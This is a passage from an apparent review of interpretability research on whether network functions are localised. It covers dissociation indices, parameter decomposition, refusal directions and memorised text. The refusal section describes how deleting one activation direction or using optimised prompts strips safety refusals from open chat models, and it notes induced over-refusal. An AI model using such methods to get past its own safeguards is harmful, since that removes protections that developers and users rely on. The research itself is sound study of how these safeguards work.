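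Sorting neurons is a special case of rotating, and rotating is a special case of applying an invertible linear map. The researchers also limited the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. Without a limit, a map could magnify differences too small to affect what the network does. The triviality result for causal abstraction shows that an analysis can become trivial when the maps are unrestricted, although it concerns maps much more flexible than these.

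The map splits the state into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. Training adjusts it until a linear readout from each part gives the right answers for that part's task. The experimenters then ran the network on new trials, deleted one part at every time step, and measured accuracy on both tasks. They summarised the result in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(\min(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_1,\Delta^{\text{sel}}_2)-\max(\Delta^{\text{col}}_1,\Delta^{\text{col}}_2),\,0\big)$$

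Each Δ<sup>sel</sup> is the accuracy a task loses when its own part is deleted, and each Δ<sup>col</sup> is the accuracy the other task loses from the same deletion. The index uses the smaller Δ<sup>sel</sup> and the larger Δ<sup>col</sup>, so a one-way dissociation cannot score well.

A second set of networks shows how the index works. These networks receive noisy evidence about motion and colour together, and a context signal tells them which to report. The averages for ten tanh networks were:

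| Deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger collateral loss is 3.6, so these averages give an index of 0.28. The highest index one could expect is only about 0.37, because both tasks offer two choices and a network reduced to guessing still gets half its answers right. But deleting the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so neither part works entirely alone.

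These networks also show why a readout isn't enough. The direction that best predicted motion strength explained 77 per cent of its variance, but deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. The network's decisions depended on a larger subspace, and the index levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions for each part. No grouping of neurons or rotation gave an index much above zero, so only a more general linear map revealed the separation.

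For Anti and DM1, two tasks chosen because they share no computation, the indices were:

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by their variance in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for the best grouping of neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. The practical maximum is again near 0.8 rather than 1, because a response counts as correct if it falls in the fifth of the circle centred on the target, so random responses would be right 20 per cent of the time. In tanh networks, then, Anti and DM1 can be damaged separately to a considerable degree, though no set of neurons is specific to either.

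### Whether the method creates the separation

Because the map is trained to separate the tasks, it might find separation in any network. Its main training objective requires each part to contain enough information to perform its task, but doesn't require damage to one part to spare the other task. However, the researchers scored the map on a rough measure of dissociation every 100 passes and kept the version that scored best, which could exaggerate the separation. They also started each linear map from a trained rotation. A rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the parts aren't at right angles. The motion and colour networks are better evidence that parts can lie at other angles, because rotations failed completely there.

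Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts as the learned ones had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the real answers. The shuffled-answer control is easy to pass because the network contains nothing that corresponds to shuffled answers.

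Overlapping tasks are a harder test. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, and the other was DM1 and a version with distracting stimuli to ignore. The best index for any linear map was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, so the method does not find separate modules, as it should not when tasks overlap.

This matters because a linear map could produce a false dissociation between tasks that share all their machinery. Let *r* be a marker in the network's state that is 1 during Anti and 0 during DM1, and let *m* be a value that both tasks need. The map can define a part whose activity is read from *r* but whose deletion also changes *m*, turning (*r*, *m*) into (0, *m* − 5*r*). Deleting that part shifts *m* by 5 during Anti and doesn't change it during DM1. A second marker would allow the reverse, and the index would be high although the tasks had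 no separate parts. Parasite features likewise read from one direction and write to another. But the overlapping tasks also have their own rule inputs, so the same false dissociation should have been possible there, and training did not produce it. That makes it a less likely explanation for the result for Anti and DM1, which is still only one pair of tasks.

### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate content from style in larger vision models, using photographs that a program had redrawn in the styles of various paintings. They tested the maps on 100 scenes, each in 100 styles. For every image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours within the style part and within the content part, then counted how many had the same style as the image. In Swin-Base, these matches were 16.1 times as common in the style part as in the content part. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation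 and 1.1 with a grouping of neurons, which is close to no separation. In ResNet models, style was hard to separate at any level.

They did the same with syntax and meaning in three language models. Each sentence had paraphrases, as well as counterparts that used the same grammatical template with different words. When the parts were groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a sentence's nearest neighbour was a paraphrase no more often in the meaning part than in the syntax part. With a linear map, the nearest neighbour was a paraphrase 79 per cent less often in the syntax part than in the meaning part.

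Two further controls make it unlikely that the maps can separate arbitrary properties. Randomly permuting the content and style labels left the scores near chance. The maps also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, as they should, because the content determines the identity.

But finding neighbours only measures what information each part contains. Nobody in these experiments deleted the syntax part to see whether the model started making grammatical mistakes. Saha and colleagues describe the results as dissociations under ablation in their summary, but they list behavioural tests as a next step for both kinds of model. By the standards used for factual recall, the results for content and style, and for syntax and meaning, show only that the representations are localised in subspaces. The evidence for the causal claim comes from the recurrent networks.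 Saha and colleagues also found that a highly predictive direction in their motion networks was dispensable, which is a good reason not to assume that the causal result extends to the other models.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

A subspace of activations shows where a network keeps information, but it doesn't show which weights do the computing. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

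$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece responds only to the part of its input along one direction, *v*, and its output lies along one direction, *u*. If *v* is (1, 0) and the activations are (0, 3), the piece contributes nothing. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces do not capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

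For every token, an additional network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay fully on, while one with importance 0 should be able to take any strength from fully off to fully on without changing the output. Training rewards low importance and penalises changes in the output when unimportant pieces are weakened in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and the others are chosen by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination.

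Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Switching both off leaves the logit unchanged, so both would look unimportant if that were the only test. But the adversary can also switch off just one, which moves the logit by 5, so both pieces have to count as important.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They split 24 weight matrices into pieces, leaving out the matrices that encode and decode tokens. The method could have used 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token, or 2.1 per cent of those in use.

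### One computation in several heads

Most pieces of an attention layer extend across all its heads. In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Researchers normally call this a previous-token head, like the ones in the circuit for indirect objects. Braun and colleagues traced the behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting only the query piece also greatly reduced this attention, while deleting most other query pieces changed average attention very little.

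Ablating only the best-known head would therefore leave the rest of the mechanism working. The heads also appear to carry largely different information forward from the earlier token, which would explain why the model uses several, though the evidence for this is weak.

However, the query piece is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens, and with a different key piece it directs attention to punctuation and line breaks further back, so it isn't a module for attending to the previous token. The head isn't one either, since it takes part in both behaviours. The interaction between two pieces corresponds to previous-token attention much better than either piece does.

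Other pairs are more specialised. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". It pairs with one key piece that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". Most of this happens in one head and a smaller part in a second, so some attention computations do roughly follow the boundaries between heads.

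### Six pieces or 150

The prompt "The princess lost" shows how much the number of pieces found depends on the test. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Braun and colleagues first looked for the pieces behind this prediction without an adversary, and found that six were enough. With only those six on, the probability rose to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two respond to "lost", after which a pronoun is likely.

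The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress the computations that would produce other words. The probability of "her" was 0.969 when the other pieces had random strengths, but fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose those strengths. A search that included an adversary kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443.

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects was also vulnerable to ablations chosen to expose its gaps. Braun and colleagues think that much published work on circuits has this flaw, because it tests a circuit by switching off everything outside it at once. Their six pieces would have looked like an excellent circuit by that test, one that predicted "her" better than the whole model.

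### What the pieces fail to reproduce

The full decomposition has the same kind of limits. The last column of the table below gives the share of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
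| Every piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.99 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 24 per cent. This is equivalent to losing more than nine tenths of the training, because late training brings only small improvements. The 205 pieces per token therefore explain the model's basic competence better than its finer abilities.

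The adversary does much more damage when it searches for longer. Braun and colleagues measured how far it moved the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. At 40.2, the altered model gives almost no probability to the tokens that the original model predicted. Some supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore very important in combination.

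### Finding a module and making one

A decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs without reflecting how the network works. Braun and colleagues imagine one with a separate piece for each text in the training data. Each piece counts as important only for its own text, and is tuned to give exactly the network's output there. With all the unimportant pieces off, the match is perfect, but the result is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network. Allowing unimportant pieces to be partly on reveals the problem, because the pieces for other texts then interfere.

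The robustness requirement can also be too strict. In a large network, an adversary might add up thousands of tiny, accidental effects from unused pieces until they change the answer, so that a sound decomposition fails the test. Braun and colleagues have no rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest considering which ablations people will want to perform, and on which inputs. This is sensible for someone planning a particular edit, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know that a behaviour has gone, because a failure might come from a combination nobody had planned.

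One way to test whether a decomposition has found real structure is to allow it more pieces. Allowing up to four times as many did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders given more features used more of them. Parameter decomposition has also recovered known mechanisms in toy models. These results suggest that the number of pieces isn't just a product of the limit the experimenter sets. Still, the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it rewards solutions in which few pieces matter. The figure of 205 depends partly on the strength of that reward.

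A subspace or a piece of a matrix can be a module, even if no neuron belongs to it, as long as damaging it impairs one function and spares others. In a brain, separate neurons are useful because they shorten the wiring and because an injury affects cells that lie close together. The units of an artificial network have no physical positions, and an engineer can delete a direction as easily as a neuron. In tanh networks, the parts for Anti and DM1 meet this standard for a module reasonably well, and the same method's failure on overlapping tasks is the best reason to think that it found them.

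The most direct test of whether the language model's pieces are separate was to edit one. Braun and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would predict "o" and complete a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They also made the change with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and elsewhere. With ten, it did less harm to nearby text but not to text in general. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, and several other pieces in the same matrix also respond to emoticons. Editing one piece can therefore control the behaviour, even though that piece does not contain all of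 it.

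## Refusal: a stereotyped reply controlled by a few directions

Developers train chat models to follow instructions but decline harmful ones, and the resulting refusals sound similar. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" are so typical that researchers often count refusals by searching for them. Refusal is the language-model behaviour that looks most like a fixed action pattern, because certain requests reliably set off such a reply. Researchers can also turn refusal on and off by changing very little inside a model, but as the emoticon edit showed, a change that controls a behaviour need not capture all of it.

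### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a direction in each model's residual stream that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and also governs refusal. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer after the researchers deleted the direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses could strain the body.

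The deletion left most other abilities nearly unchanged. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

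Some of that loss seems to come from choosing the direction imprecisely. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal but leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting a direction of the original kind lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting one of theirs lowered it only to 56.7. They found that random directions had much less effect on refusal, so refusal isn't just an ability that any damage would impair.

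This is good evidence of causal localisation, but it is only a single dissociation, and Arditi and colleagues selected each direction for its strong effect on refusal and weak effect on everything else. They describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In the Llama 2 models, deleting the direction was much less effective when the usual opening instructions preceded the request, so something else can apparently also make these models refuse.

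### Several directions with one effect

Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions control refusal. These directions form a cone, so any mixture of them with positive weights also controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism. Suppose a token's activations along two such directions are (*r*, *v*) = (1, 2), and the next layer adds half of *v* to *r*, giving (2, 2). Deleting *v* before that layer gives (1, 0), so *r* ends up at 1 instead of 2. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interference between refusal directions, so they looked for pairs in which deleting one direction barely changed how strongly the other appeared at any layer. They found several directions that were independent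 in this sense, though each new one had a weaker effect on refusal than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together weakened refusal further, as one would expect if they contributed to refusal separately.

However, a direction that can influence refusal may normally play little part in it. The search rewarded directions for producing particular replies, which the researchers had generated using a direction of the original kind. They acknowledge that using the same target replies throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also showed that text in the prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, but they had optimised the text to do this, so the result is little evidence of what happens with ordinary requests.

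Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead sorted refusals by reason. Their 11 categories include harmful requests, vague requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. Each category had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the rest.

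Yet adding almost any of these directions had the same effect, which was to make the model refuse far more often. Each unaltered model refused half of the prompts in its test set. With any one of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 92 per cent of the harmless ones. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate, but each of the other ten raised it to at least 90 per cent. Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain why the effects were so similar. Some were common to many categories, though a larger number appeared in only one or a few.

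The evidence from deletion is less clear. Deleting a direction computed from all 11 categories removed between 69.5 and 87.1 per cent of refusals, depending on the model, which supports a common core. Joad and colleagues write that deleting the safety direction nearly abolished safety refusals, but this is hard to reconcile with their own count for Gemma, where deleting it removed only 1.8 per cent of refusals.

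The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The one for questions that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Others produced moral judgements or warnings about illegality. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two components of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, one producing safety language and the other a "meta-style" deflection. Ablating the safety component in a late layer changed some refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Refusals therefore have several typical forms, and Barlow's term "modal" suits them better than "fixed". The test for a response routine requires that refusals vary less than other replies, and counting stock phrases can't establish whether they do.

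### The switch and the machinery

Gemma's reply about yoga shows how little information a controlling direction needs to contain. The researchers added the same vector they would have added for any other request, and the model gave an objection specific to yoga. The vector switched on the refusal, but other parts of the model must have produced the objection and its wording.

A single refusal direction may be a channel that many parts of the network use. In the password example, either one neuron or a thousand could produce "Access denied". A refusal direction allows an intermediate design, in which a thousand neurons read one direction and each makes "I cannot" slightly more likely. Deleting the direction would remove all their contributions at once, even if every neuron also did other work. Many parts can also write to the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight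 attention heads that contributed most to it, which normally attend to the text of the request.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish finding a part that plays a given role from finding out what each part does. Researchers studying refusal have mostly done the former. They start with the behaviour and look for a direction that controls it, so they can succeed without learning what else the direction does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports testing directions, subspaces, layers and attention heads, and finding none whose removal took away refusal without comparable harm to other replies. It did not test MLP neurons or sparse features.

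*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that makes refusal depend on several directions rather than one, so that any of them can sustain it. Deleting all ten directions that the researchers identified raised the share of successful attacks only from 0 to 1 per cent. A comparison method also produced several directions that could cause refusals, but removing them raised the share to 97 per cent. Having several such directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing when some of them are removed.

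### Judging harm and refusing

If the direction represented harm, deleting it should change how the model assesses a request as well as how it replies. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software marks the end of each user request with a few added tokens. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last added token.

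The informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the request, these cases mostly grouped with other requests by whether they were harmful. At the end of the added tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse them. The models seem to encode harmfulness at one point and refusal slightly later.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction at each point. In Llama 3, adding the harm direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. To tell the two directions apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No", so that judging a request harmful would lead to a positive answer. The results for Qwen2 were broadly as follows.

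| Request | Usual answer | Effect of the harm direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it moves answers to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it moves answers to "No" | Subtracting it generally leaves "Certainly" |

The refusal direction behaves as though it represents saying no, whatever the question. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", whereas if it represented harm, adding it should have turned "No" into "Certainly". This partly answers a question that Arditi and colleagues left open, although they studied more models.

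Refusal is at most partly encapsulated from the model's judgement of harm. When Llama 2 refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request usually still grouped the request with harmless ones. The model refused despite having this information, much as a person flinches from a snake they know is behind glass. But adding the harm direction caused refusals, so refusal does depend on that judgement at least some of the time.

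Even that conclusion is tentative, because the judgement may not affect the process that produces the refusal. A better test would add a fact that makes an alarming request plainly harmless, then check whether the judgement changes while the model still refuses.

Conversely, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still distinguish them from harmless ones. After Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgement of harm was almost unchanged. Some attempts to get round refusals also weakened the refusal signal and left this judgement intact, but attempts that relied on persuasion sometimes changed the judgement itself.

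### What triggers a refusal

The trigger does not have to be a particular word or phrase. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request that spelled out "bomb" in separate letters. Features that combined the letters into the word activated others for bombs and weapons. Those features then activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which promoted "I", the first token of the reply. Unlike a filter that matches forbidden strings, the refusal could start only after the model had computed the meaning.

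Models also decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found a "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default. When the model recognises the person or thing in a question, features for known entities inhibit this response and allow an answer. A researcher looking for a feature that starts the response to an unfamiliar name might therefore find nothing.

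Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default adds 4 to the logit of a reply that declines to answer, and recognising a name subtracts 6. The net effect is 4 for an unfamiliar name, which makes the model more likely to decline, and −2 for a famous one, which makes it more likely to answer. Disabling the features for known entities should then make the model decline questions it could have answered. Activating them for an unfamiliar name should make it hallucinate, meaning that it confidently invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations arise when the default is mistakenly inhibited in this way.

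In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) steered a chat model along directions that indicate whether it recognises an entity. This could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't know. The directions came from the base model, the version before chat training, so chat training apparently reused an existing mechanism.

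This response may be linked to safety refusals. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for requests they classed as beyond a model's abilities was distinct from those for harmful requests, but adding it made models refuse almost everything. Lack of ability and harm may therefore be separate triggers for partly the same mechanism. This remains a guess about Claude, which they did not test. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other refusals in Claude may work differently.

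### Whether a refusal runs to its end

Once a model starts a refusal, it usually completes it, but it may be choosing each word based on the words before it rather than following a sequence prepared in advance. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", another sentence of refusal is the most natural continuation, even for a model with no special refusal routine.

Research on safety training makes this explanation more likely. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that much of its effect is on the first few tokens of a reply. These tokens influence what follows, so a reply that begins by complying tends to continue that way. Qi and colleagues also trained models to return to refusing after such a beginning, which made them more resistant to some common attacks.

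The effect is shallow because of how developers usually train models, and other training can extend it further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, with a version that presents the training in stages. Across three models tested on 200 unsafe replies, average suppression of tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Staged training therefore made unsafe text less likely far into a reply, but this doesn't show that the model would go back to refusing, since it can stop producing unsafe text in other ways.

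A model may also continue an unsafe reply while holding information that could have stopped it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of a reply. A linear readout distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones much better at these tokens than at the last ordinary token, and it improved as the reply grew longer. The text so far therefore contained enough information to recognise the harm, but the model may have made that assessment only because of the inserted tokens.

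Testing the comparison with the goose requires interrupting a refusal, which none of these experiments does. A researcher could replace a few words in the middle of a refusal with words from a helpful reply and see whether the model returns to refusing. Evidence that safety training acts mostly on the opening tokens suggests that the model would not, at least with standard training.

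## Memorised text and implanted triggers: fixed outputs with and without a separable mechanism

Recitation is the clearest case of a fixed output in a language model. A model that recites a software licence or the first line of a novel produces the same words every time, whereas a refusal has to suit the request. Even a fixed output need not be stored in a separate place from which an engineer could delete it, and a network with two weights is enough to show this.

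### An output with no part of its own

Let the weights be *w* = (1, 1.75). The network multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input and adds the results. Suppose its response to (1, 0) is the memorised item we want to delete.

| Input | Original weights (1, 1.75) | First weight set to zero (0, 1.75) | After subtracting (1, −0.75), giving (0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
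| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

If the network only ever receives the first two inputs, zeroing the first weight deletes the item but also lowers the response to the other input from 2 to 1.4. Subtracting (1, −0.75) from the weights deletes only the item, because that direction is at right angles to the other input, (0.6, 0.8). The item therefore has a separable mechanism, although no single weight contains it.

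The third input makes the deletion impossible. To remove the first response, the first weight must be 0. To keep the second response, the second weight must then be 2.5, and this changes the third response from 0.8 to 2. No other weights will do, because the first input is a combination of the other two:

$$(1,0)=\frac{(0.6,\,0.8)-(-0.6,\,0.8)}{1.2},\qquad \frac{2-0.8}{1.2}=1$$

Any network of this kind that outputs 2 and 0.8 for the other inputs must output 1 for this one. The response is perfectly reliable, but no change to the weights can remove it without changing at least one of the others. In general, a weight change can remove a nonzero response and preserve the others if and only if its input is not a weighted sum of the other inputs. Rank-one edits of facts also affect outputs about similar subjects for a related reason.

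In a nonlinear network, we could instead add a neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.8), where *x*₁ is the first number in the input, and subtract five times its activation from the output. The three responses are then 0, 2 and 0.8, as required. The new neuron suppresses the response to one input, but the original weights that produced that response are still there, and the slightly different input (0.8, 0) still gives 0.8.

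### Wrong labels in image classifiers

Early work on where networks store memorised items mostly used image classifiers. *SoK* (2023), a review of the subject, concluded that memorisation can be localised, but noted that researchers disagreed on the specifics. A common view was that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this view by giving 10 per cent of the training images a wrong label chosen at random. A network can learn such a label only by memorising the image. After training, the researchers reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with every other layer frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had not seen those images since it was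 reset. The other layers must already have contained the necessary information.

They then zeroed neurons one at a time, choosing the one that seemed most important for a given image, until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, they zeroed whole channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 removals for a wrongly labelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

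The small number of channels suggests that memorised labels depend on few parts of the network, but these labels may just be fragile because the network scores them only slightly higher than other labels. Maini and colleagues also found that accuracy on the other training images was about 10 per cent higher after removing the channels for a wrongly labelled image than after removing those for a correctly labelled one. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the removals had been the same size, because removing five channels would normally do less harm than removing sixteen.

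*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which studied 12 language classification tasks layer by layer, suggests that researchers disagree about which layers are responsible for memorisation partly because they define it differently. Recited text differs even more from these cases, because a wrong label is one choice from a short list, while a recited paragraph is a sequence of words, many of which the model might have predicted without having memorised anything.

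### Searching for a paragraph's weights

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open language model, that reproduce memorised paragraphs. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. Its output matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of 13,450 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it matched at most the first ten of those 50 tokens.

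They first replaced single tokens in the prompt. Sometimes one distinctive word controlled most of the recitation. In one passage, the word "email" appeared about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, and changing it shortened the match by 45 tokens. The model usually continued with different but sensible text. On average, though, memorised passages were harder to disrupt than other passages.

To find the relevant weights, the researchers calculated how each weight should change to make memorised passages less likely while leaving the model's other continuations alone. They then adjusted only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest calculated changes. This disrupted the memorised passages more than adjusting every weight did, and harmed other passages less. Adjusting a random 0.1 per cent did not work. One attention head in an early layer stood out, but memorisation was otherwise spread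 across layers and types of component. The head mostly attends to rare tokens, so it may help identify the passage without storing what comes next.

This is better evidence than most edits of facts provide, because the comparison with randomly chosen weights shows that the choice of weights matters. But 0.1 per cent of this model is roughly 100,000 weights, and the result does not show that they are specific to any one passage.

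Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed that problem by testing five search methods in two ways. In the first test, they trained only a small, randomly chosen set of MLP weights to memorise a new sentence, then checked whether each method could find that set. All five showed some ability to do so. In the second, they searched for the neurons behind text that a model had memorised during ordinary training, then switched off the neurons they found.

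The best method, which learns which neurons to prune, did well on both tests. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons it selected made the model forget an average of 57.7 per cent of the tokens in the target passage. However, the same neurons were also relevant to other memorised passages, and none of the methods could erase one passage while sparing the rest.

The first test shows that the methods can find a location where one exists. Passages learned in ordinary training, which the methods failed to isolate in the second test, are therefore probably less separate than those the researchers planted. They may still have separate mechanisms that these methods miss, such as directions that run across many neurons.

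### Recitation and general language ability

The strongest evidence against a separate store comes from comparing a model that has seen a passage with a nearly identical model that has not. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, created such pairs from partly trained Pythia models. They continued training one copy on its usual data, as a control, and the other on the same data with a few examples replaced by new passages, repeated at regular intervals. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages published after the original data had been collected. They also made a version of each passage with its tokens shuffled.

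A model can sometimes produce text that looks recited without having memorised it. Researchers examined passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter model recited despite apparently having seen them very rarely, and found four types. Just over half followed a template whose variable parts were in the prompt. The others were variants of more common texts, continued a simple pattern such as a list of numbers, or combined familiar phrases. When the researchers trained the same model once on a new passage, in a batch of 128 examples, it could recite at most about 12 tokens of it.

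*Guess or Recall?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the attention patterns of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. It classifies a significant share of extractable passages as guesses, and finds no distinct attention mechanism for passages memorised after few repetitions. The study did not examine MLP blocks, so they may still contain one.

Huang and colleagues also found that better models memorise more. Copies saved later in training reproduced longer passages than earlier copies, and in all but one comparison they reproduced ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. If a model looked up a passage by some unique string, shuffled text should be at least as easy to reproduce, since it is full of unusual combinations. This argument is not decisive, because unpredictable text contains more information per token, and any kind of memory would need more room to store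 it.

Their experiments on activations are more direct. While a model recited a passage, they replaced its activation at one token of the prompt, in one layer, with an activation from unrelated text. Some recited tokens changed. Others did not, such as a closing bracket, which depended on the opening bracket before it. Most of the tokens that depended on the prompt were still affected by replacements in the middle layers, where activations represent more than the identity of single words. No single activation in the prompt controlled the whole passage. If several activations carry the same information, replacing one at a time may understate how much the recitation depends on the prompt.

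### Moving a memory between two models

The researchers next used the control model to measure how much of the recited text a model can predict without having memorised it. They analysed 2,000 tokens from 120 passages recited by a model with 160 million parameters. The control model, which had never seen the passages, predicted about 25 per cent of the tokens correctly. No deletion should be expected to remove that 25 per cent, because the model would produce those tokens even if it had not memorised the passages.

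For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the memorising model into the control model. Copying the final layer's activations made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85 per cent of cases, so the two models' activations were largely interchangeable. But no single intervention made the control model produce four correct tokens in a row.

To test a particular MLP block, they compared three interventions. All three copied the rest of the residual stream at that layer from the memorising model. They differed in how the MLP block's contribution was produced:

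- In the first, the control model's block worked on its own input, and *p*<sub>none</sub> is how often the memorised token appeared.
- In the second, the control model's block received the memorising model's input, which gives *p*<sub>in</sub>.
- In the third, the block's output came directly from the memorising model, which gives *p*<sub>out</sub>.

The share of the block's effect that ordinary weights can reproduce is then

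$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the memorised token appears 10 per cent of the time with the first intervention, 34 per cent with the second and 50 per cent with the third. Then *R* is (34 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 60 per cent, so weights that never learned the passage can produce most of the memorising block's effect.

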